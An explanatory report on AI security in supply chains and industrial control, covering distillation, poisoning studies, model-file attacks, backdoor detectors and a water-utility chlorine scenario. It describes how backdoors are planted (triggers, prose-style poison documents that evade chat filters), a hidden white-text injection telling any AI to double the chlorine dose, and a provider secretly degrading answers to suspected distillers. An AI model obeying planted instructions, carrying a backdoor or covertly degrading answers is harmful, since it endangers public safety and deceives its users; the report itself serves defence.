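The Next Web objects that every false positive gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer has no way of knowing. For the water utility, this would be a loss of integrity caused by its own supplier. The utility's application might send thousands of similar requests about pumps every day, and detectors look for that kind of repetition. Attestation wouldn't reveal that answers were being degraded if the approved software was designed to degrade them. A supplier to critical infrastructure could avoid the problem by promising in the contract to block suspicious requests openly.

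Anthropic has already used hidden interventions for a related purpose. Willison (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said it would make the model less effective for people developing rival models and would not tell them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards against distillation, however, were visible to the user.

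### Theft, breach of contract or competition

US officials and companies often call distillation theft. Their critics reply that US developers trained their own models on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing these companies over copyrighted material. It adds that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate work. Fudan University's centre for AI governance goes further and treats the accusation as a justification for new technology controls and a sign of US unease about China's open models.

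The right label for distillation depends on how it is done. Opening accounts under false identities is deceptive however the answers are used. Using the answers to train a competing model can break the provider's terms of use, but that is a contract dispute, and the terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country. "Theft" is harder to justify for answers that the provider sold, especially as the provider still has its model. The word fits better when someone tricks a model into revealing reasoning that the provider deliberately withheld. Testing a rival's model with a few thousand questions is much like studying any competitor's product, which is a normal part of business.

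The law may change. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April, would require the US government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions could reach companies that ignore a provider's terms, but the government would have to decide which distillation is malicious, and secret evidence would make that decision hard to contest. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's April plan would frighten Chinese labs. Alibaba's alleged campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

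## Poisoned training data and altered model files

A provider that secretly alters its answers to a suspected distiller is tampering with that company's training data. The provider's own training data can also be tampered with, because much of it comes from web pages that anyone can write or edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison.

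### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

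The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain keyword. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the keyword, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour because they could measure it right after the first stage of training. Many other backdoors, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

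To detect gibberish, the researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when the text is less predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p) ÷ n)

Here p is the probability of each token and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as unpredictable as if each token were picked at random from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the keyword, and counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, perplexity rose by more than 200 with 250 poisoned documents, while the attack failed with 100.

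A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was a tiny share of the training data:

- For the smallest model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000.
- For the largest model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned data. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

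Dilution does help against a cruder attack that just makes the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured perplexity on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

The 2025 experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model do something dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, not writing enough pages.

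### Planting a harmful command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published a year later, tested both harmful behaviour and later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

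When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name. The researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each request containing such a path, and it issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. It did so in about half of single attempts. With 32 attempts, the figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. An unusual string of characters worked less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

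The file path is also a more dangerous trigger because the victim's own files supply it. A water utility's agent might come across a folder with the utility's name many times a day. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean ones on capability tests, so a buyer's ordinary tests would not reveal the problem.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between the two in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. For the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with prose documents and 3.2% with imitation conversations. A filter that looked for chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective documents.

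This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 experiment. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the unusual string, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. The 2025 finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to a simple, harmless backdoor, and there is no evidence yet that it holds for a working attack on an agent.

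It is also uncertain whether larger models are always more vulnerable. They were more vulnerable in the runs with 0.1% poison, but with 50,000 documents and the unusual string, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Those were single runs, and results varied even between repeats of the same set-up, from 24% to 84% for the middle model with the file-path trigger.

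### From a web comment to the training data

An attacker still has to get the poison past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for someone who posts comments automatically on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into saved copies of the pages. The chance that a comment on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of three rates:

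3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to one large open dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the training data. The attacker could cut that to about 6,300 by ignoring pages without comments. But the test comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough even for the gibberish backdoor. Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, didn't work because their content was missing from the extracted text.

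Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text could bias a model towards one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After the model was trained on clean conversations, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model never poisoned.

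Larger models kept less of this bias after later training, whereas larger agents in the study by Hu and colleagues kept more of the backdoor. The difference may come from what the clean training covers. Ordinary conversations include many requests for comparisons and recommendations but rarely an attacker's trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

Developers could reduce the risk by removing comments before training, which would be simple but would also discard a lot of honest discussion. They could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

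### Fine-tuning data

A developer or customer can adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The utility might use its own maintenance records. A contractor who prepares the examples could plant poisoned ones, but an outsider couldn't do so by posting on the web.

Adding clean data also offers little protection during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. These experiments are better evidence of a practical danger than the gibberish test because the planted behaviour was harmful.

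The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to make an agent use its software tools in a hidden way when triggered. In 161 training runs, they never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. They often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. The training error, which engineers normally watch, showed no sign of the attack.

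*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, but they are another reason not to call a dataset safe just because only a small percentage of it is suspect.

### A fake package in PyTorch

An attacker can also target the software that loads and runs a model. The developers of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI software packages, described such an attack in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain* (2022). PyTorch's experimental version relied on a component called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The installation program gave PyPI priority, so it downloaded the malicious package instead of the real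 one.

Anyone who installed the experimental version of PyTorch on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the compromised component. When it ran, it collected system information, login keys and other files from the user's computer and sent them out disguised as requests for internet addresses. The attack did not affect the stable version. The developers removed the component, renamed it and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

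The attack could have led to theft or tampering at many companies, because a login key stolen from an AI engineer could give access to the machine where a model's weights are stored. The attacker didn't have to alter a model or break into PyTorch's servers.

### What hashes, signatures and safe formats prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that two copies of a model are identical. A hash doesn't show who made the file. If an attacker replaces both the model and the hash on a download page, the new hash will still match the new model.

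A digital signature adds the identity of the signer. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. A large model usually consists of many files, so the signing software calculates a hash for each one and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature, which shows that nobody has added, removed or changed a listed file since the publisher signed. The publisher can use its own key or certificate, or a service called Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log.

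Requiring PyTorch's signature at installation would have exposed the fake torchtriton package. However, a signature can't show that a model was clean when the publisher signed it.

An attack on Ultralytics, a popular package for computer vision, shows the same problem with software. In December 2024 attackers compromised the automated process that built its releases and inserted a program for mining cryptocurrency. According to PyPI's analysis, the first malicious versions came through the project's genuine publishing process. Their signed records of origin were therefore accurate even though the software was malicious.

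Provenance records can list where each dataset came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it. If a supplier later discovers poisoned data, the developer can use the records to find every model trained on it. But the records are only as reliable as the people and systems that made them, and a web page may have been poisoned before anyone recorded it.

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening one can run an attacker's program. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only the weights and a short description of them. A correctly written loader can therefore read the file without running any code from it, although the weights may still contain a backdoor.

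Scanners look for dangerous instructions in model files that can contain code. They are useful against known tricks, but a clean scan doesn't prove a file is safe. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanner had missed. The attackers had packed the files in an unusual way and damaged them so that the code ran before the loader reached the fault.

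### Changing the weights in memory

None of these checks covers changes to the weights after the server has loaded them. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto altered an image-recognition model in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor by running a program that read nearby memory cells so rapidly that a stored bit flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. One well-chosen flip cut the model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. The file on disk was unchanged, so its signature would still have been valid.

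The attacker's program had to run on the same processor as the model, which is possible in some shared data centres. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. A sudden collapse in accuracy is easy to notice. A backdoor would be less noticeable, but it would require a precise change that is much harder to make by flipping bits. An intruder with full access to the server could overwrite the weights directly, so operators should also periodically compare the weights in memory with the signed file.

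### How well detectors find backdoors

A buyer who can't inspect the training data can still check the finished model for backdoors. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years funding and testing ways to do this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, and is fast but much less effective on large models. The other works backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but needs much more computing power.

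The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which models develop without an attacker. A model may learn, for example, to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a flaw. A detector may also flag it, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs to search.

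Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and checks how the model reacts to them. Microsoft said the scanner had a low false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code. AI News notes that the scanner needs the model's weights and can't repair a model, so a buyer's main option after an alarm is to discard the model.

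Researchers outside Microsoft tested the scanner's central assumption, that a poisoned model will reveal its trigger if it generates enough text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 samples from a poisoned model related to its backdoor, which was triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner is mainly meant to find fixed phrases, so this result shows a limit of the method more than a failure at its intended task.

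Four other tests give figures for false alarms:

- *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline.
- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes two methods that don't need the weights. One feeds a model's output back to it, and the other repeats the same prompt.
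- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner that labels each model clean, suspicious or backdoored.
- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models.

| Test | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | 92.5% accuracy overall, on one backdoored model | None |
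| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feeding output back | Trigger found in 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |
| The same study, repeating the prompt | Trigger found in 0.83% of attempts | None in 1,200 attempts |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 clean models labelled suspicious |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, original score | Every backdoored model | 2 of 6 clean models |
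| The same study, adjusted score | Every backdoored model | None of 6 clean models |

Most of these tests are too small to establish a false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear six in a row about 5% of the time. The original score's two false alarms appeared when the researchers changed the speed of training. A buyer usually doesn't know how a supplier trained its model, so similar false alarms could easily happen in practice.

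Methods that need no weights rarely find a trigger in a single attempt, but a tester can make many attempts. At 2.16% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would find a trigger about 99% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 0.17% per attempt, they would also flag about 29% of clean models. The 2.16% is an average, though, and results varied widely between models. Feeding output back found triggers in 7% of attempts on one model and in none of 200 on another.

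False alarms also matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would raise about ten false alarms for every backdoor it caught. The utility could still reject a flagged model if others were available, but it shouldn't treat a clean result as proof of safety.

### The 2025 guidance and the SL5 draft

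In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, guidance for organisations that train or use AI. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. For example, a utility's model might become less accurate as new pumps replace those in its training data.

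Much of what the agencies recommend is ordinary data security applied to AI. They recommend obtaining data from reliable sources, recording its origin, using hashes to check that it hasn't changed in storage or in transit, and signing approved changes. They also recommend encryption, access limits, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

The guidance is more specific about web data. Some large datasets contain only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put new material there. If the dataset's publisher includes a hash of each original page or image, a developer can reject anything that has changed. But if an attacker edits a site just before the publisher takes its snapshot, the hash will match the poisoned version. The guidance is voluntary, and most of its measures protect data that someone has already judged trustworthy. They do less to help a developer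 judge billions of pages in the first place.

The same difficulty affects the draft SL5 standard, in which Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of poisoned and other hostile material "an open research problem". In the meantime, they require outside data to pass through a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Screening there must cover everything a model might read, including code, images, audio and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for training data. Anything that fails must be quarantined.

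The human reviewers may check a sample of the quarantined material rather than all of it, as long as the sample is large enough to test the tools. They can correct false alarms, but if they see only flagged material, they won't find poison that the tools missed. For a company that trains on much of the public web, the staging area therefore mainly limits the damage from known attacks. Developers must also fund research into better detection.

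A buyer can also limit what a backdoor can do, which Hu and colleagues consider more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. In their attack, the agent had to issue a particular kind of command, whatever the trigger was. A separate program could block that command, or ask a person to confirm it, even if the poisoning had gone undetected. This works best for agents that need only a few permitted actions. It would help much less against a poisoned coding assistant that inserted a subtle flaw into otherwise useful software, a kind of backdoor Hu and colleagues did not test.

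## AI inside industrial control systems: the 2025 joint guidance

The pumps and valves in industrial plants accept only a few simple commands, which makes it easier to limit what a poisoned or faulty model can do. But one bad command can still injure people or cut off a town's water. The computers that monitor and run such physical processes are called operational technology (OT).

Engineers usually describe these computers as a stack of layers, called the Purdue model. At the water utility, a sensor measures how much chlorine is in the water. A controller, a small, rugged computer, adjusts the dosing pump to keep the chlorine at a target level, called the set point. Operators watch the process and change set points from a supervisory computer. Systems for the whole site, such as the database of past readings, are in the layer above, and the business network, which handles email and billing,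 is at the top. Many attackers start at the top and work down. In a 2023 survey of industrial organisations by the cybersecurity training company SANS, the most common way in was a break-in to ordinary IT systems that then spread towards the plant (38%).

The table shows where AI fits into these layers, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance led by the US and Australian cyber agencies.

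| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory computers and operators' screens | Warning of early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored readings | Forecasting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
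| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

Some of these uses are established, and others are only possible. AI at levels 0 to 3 consists mostly of predictive models trained on sensor readings, while language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5.

It is unclear how many plants rely on AI. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that adoption is moving faster than security monitoring. But *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by two security vendors, that found robust deployment at fewer than 8% of industrial companies. Both could be right if many companies are experimenting with AI but few have finished deploying it. Lee also runs a security vendor, Dragos, so both sources have a commercial interest in the subject.

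### Three systems in use

A few companies let AI change settings directly. In 2018 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind described a system that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the selected settings to the local control system, which checked them against safety limits before applying them. An earlier version had only recommended settings, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to follow. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%.

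In 2022 an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting the valves itself. The plant later adopted the system for regular use.

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California, uses AI much more cautiously. In 2024 its owner announced an assistant, made by the start-up Atomic Canyon, that helps staff find information in the station's huge collection of technical documents. The assistant has no part in running the reactor.

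These are the companies' own accounts. Neither of the systems that changed settings was a language model, so their success is little evidence that a chatbot could safely do the same job.

### What the agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries published the voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. Contributors included the oil company BP and several security vendors. The guidance's four principles cover understanding AI, deciding whether to use it, governing it and preparing for its failure.

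Understanding AI means knowing how it can fail in a plant. A model may become less accurate when the process changes, or raise so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention. Staff may also forget how to run the equipment without it. CISA and its partners suggest training operators to check a model's output against other sensors and against what they can see, hear or feel.

Before adopting AI, an owner should ask whether an established technology would be good enough. The agencies give the fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare.

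The owner also has to consider what data the model will need. Network diagrams and descriptions of control logic remain useful to attackers for years. A pressure or temperature reading normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on it may retain traces of it much longer. Protecting the plant's data can therefore mean protecting the weights of a model trained on it.

Governance means deciding who is responsible for the model and testing it before it can affect the process. Tests should begin on equipment built for testing, then move to a realistic copy of the plant, and only then to the plant itself. The agencies admit that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment, and an auditor may be unable to trace why a model made a decision.

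To prepare for failure, owners should list every AI component and everything that depends on it. They should log each component's inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They should also set a performance threshold in advance, and return the plant to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI falls below it.

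### Language models and human oversight

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. They warn that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers.

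The wording does not rule out using a language model for advice. Choosing a chlorine dose is a safety decision in this sense, because too little chlorine can let germs survive and far too much can make people ill. A water utility could use a language model to find a procedure or summarise a fault report, as long as a qualified operator decides what to do.

For other kinds of AI, CISA and its partners are less strict, advising owners to "limit", rather than ban, active control without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI acts directly on a process, a problem can get worse before operators notice. In those cases, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

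A person who approves every recommendation without checking it adds little protection. The agencies therefore want operators to know the conditions in which a model tends to fail and how many of its alarms are likely to be false. They recommend tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is unclear whether these are good enough for OT. They don't specify what evidence would justify removing the operator.

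### What to demand from suppliers

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an owner may acquire it without deciding to. Some of this AI needs an internet connection. The agencies advise owners to demand contracts that specify every AI feature. Suppliers should list the software components, say where the models run, and disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

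Two other demands would matter more in an emergency. The owner should ask whether the product can work on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and should be able to switch off its AI features. If a pump controller stopped working whenever its AI feature was off, the utility would have no fallback.

A small utility may have little power to insist on any of this, because a supplier that knows its customers depend on it has less reason to accept their terms. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 58% of respondents said they would have to shut down or couldn't operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. In the same survey, 42% said switching suppliers would take one to three years.

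### False readings at the chlorine pump

Suppose that the water utility uses a predictive model to recommend chlorine doses and a language model to answer operators' questions about maintenance. The plant treats 20 million litres of water a day. Impurities use up some of the chlorine, and the rest stays in the water to protect it on its way to customers:

remaining chlorine = dose − chlorine used up

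The impurities normally use up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the utility wants 1 milligram to remain, so it adds 2 milligrams per litre, or 40 kilograms a day. Engineers have programmed the controller to reject any dose below 1.5 or above 3 milligrams per litre, and the AI cannot change these limits.

An attacker tampers with the chlorine sensor so that it always reads 0.2. Because the reading never rises, the model keeps recommending a higher dose. The controller caps the dose at 3 milligrams per litre. That leaves 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the water, which is wasteful but below the US limit of 4 milligrams per litre, measured as a yearly average.

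If the sensor always reads too high, the model recommends less and less chlorine until it reaches the lower limit of 1.5 milligrams. At that dose, 0.5 milligrams would normally remain. But if a storm washes enough dirt into the reservoir to use up 1.6 milligrams, no chlorine will be left, so a fixed limit that is safe on most days can still fail.

To catch this, the utility needs a measurement that the attacker can't alter, such as a second sensor on a separate circuit or a water sample that an operator tests by hand. It can't rely on its security software to detect it. According to SANS, industrial organisations in 2025 monitored controllers and field devices much less well than the higher levels of their systems.

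CISA and its partners prefer one-way data flow, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. An intruder who takes over the supplier's cloud then can't use the AI's connection to reach the sensors. This design does nothing against someone who is already inside the plant.

False readings could also mislead an ordinary controller. A model that uses many more measurements, such as temperature and cloudiness, gives an attacker more to falsify, including some that operators rarely look at. But the model could also detect when one sensor's readings don't match the others, so adding AI could make this attack easier or harder.

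The controller's limits help only if the attacker can't change them. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on hundreds of US water systems, where many of the affected devices were needlessly connected to the internet and had default passwords or no passwords.

### A poisoned update

Now suppose an intruder at the supplier adds a backdoor to a new version of the dosing model. The backdoor makes the model recommend the lowest possible dose whenever the water becomes cloudy, as it does after a storm. The supplier signs the update without knowing about the change, so the signature is valid.

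The utility first runs the new version on old data, then alongside the current version for several weeks without acting on its advice. If the two versions disagree, engineers investigate before installing the new one. These tests would catch a crude fault within hours, but they would catch the backdoor only if they included cloudy water. The utility should therefore include storms and other rare conditions, though a backdoor with a more specific trigger could still go undetected.

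If the backdoor gets through, an operator who knows that dirty water needs more chlorine should reject the model's advice. The controller's minimum chlorine dose is the last safeguard, but it is too low for this storm. The utility also keeps the previous version of the model so it can switch back as soon as someone notices the problem.

A staged update takes longer, so if the new version fixes a security flaw, the flaw stays open during several weeks of testing. The utility could shorten the tests for urgent fixes and ask operators to work out the dose themselves until the tests are complete.

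### An instruction hidden in a maintenance document

The third attack is a prompt injection. An intruder hacks a contractor's computer and adds a line of white text on a white background to a maintenance document. The line is an instruction for any AI reading it to report that the chlorine sensor has a known fault and that the dose should be doubled. An operator can't see the text, but the language model reads it with the rest of the document.

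The outcome depends mainly on the model's permissions. If the model can change set points, it might set a dose of 4 milligrams per litre. The controller would reject that dose but accept one of 3 milligrams. If the model can only read documents and display text, it can't change any set points. With one-way data flow, it has no route to the controller even if someone gives it the wrong permissions.

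The operator might still believe the false advice. The utility can reduce this risk by having the software show the passage each answer is based on, and by requiring the same approval for unusual doses as for other process changes. A call to the contractor would probably expose the fraud.

If operators no longer trust either model, they can turn both off. The controller then keeps dosing to the last set point a person approved, and operators adjust that set point using their own measurements. This is much less demanding than operating every pump by hand because the ordinary automation keeps running.

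### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Older software had a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a command into a form and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that this solution isn't available for language models, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Training can make a model less likely to obey an instruction in a document, but can't guarantee that it won't.

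Defences often look better in their developers' tests than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers had mostly tested against fixed collections of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

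Commercial models have become more resistant to prompt injection. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test using especially strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Later models may do better, but an attacker who can plant many documents still gets many attempts.

Developers can get firmer guarantees by restricting what the model can do after it reads untrusted text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues split the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools, so an instruction in a document can't add a step to the plan. With this protection, the system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended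 system.

That is a modest drawback for a much stronger guarantee. But the document can still contain false information. If the utility's plan is to look up the recommended dose and display it, an attacker can't make the system do anything else but can still change the number it displays.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

Official advice on agents also relies on limiting the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. One example is an agent that monitors email and downloads malware because a phishing message contains instructions to do so.

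*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also want a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Changing a chlorine dose would also need approval under this advice.

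Practice may already be moving past this advice. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance in May, it noted that organisations were increasingly integrating agents into "mission-critical environments". In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a more gradual approach, advising organisations to start with low-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and wider permissions. For a utility, that could mean letting an agent draft maintenance schedules for a year before considering it for tasks closer to the pumps. A good record with schedules would still be weak evidence that the agent could handle chlorine dosing safely, because the two tasks can go wrong in different ways.

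### Can plants still run by hand?

Manual operation is the last fallback in the joint guidance, and many plants may not have it. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report published by the OT Cyber Coalition on 17 November 2026, argues that keeping essential services running during an attack should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition is an industry body for companies that sell security for industrial systems, and its report drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry.

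The coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI tools for defenders, and resilience. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), they include better protection for old equipment that can't be updated and more funding for operators that are short of money. The coalition's members could profit from much of this spending, which is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

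In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know. That leaves 11%, so the survey doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail. The large number who didn't know may be more worrying, because a plant that has never tried manual operation is unlikely to manage it well in an emergency.

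SANS asked about running critical processes safely without central control systems, which is much harder than running them without AI. A utility that lost only its dosing model would still have its controllers and supervisory computers. The 15% figure is relevant to AI mainly when an attack also disables those systems, or when an owner has made them depend on the AI.

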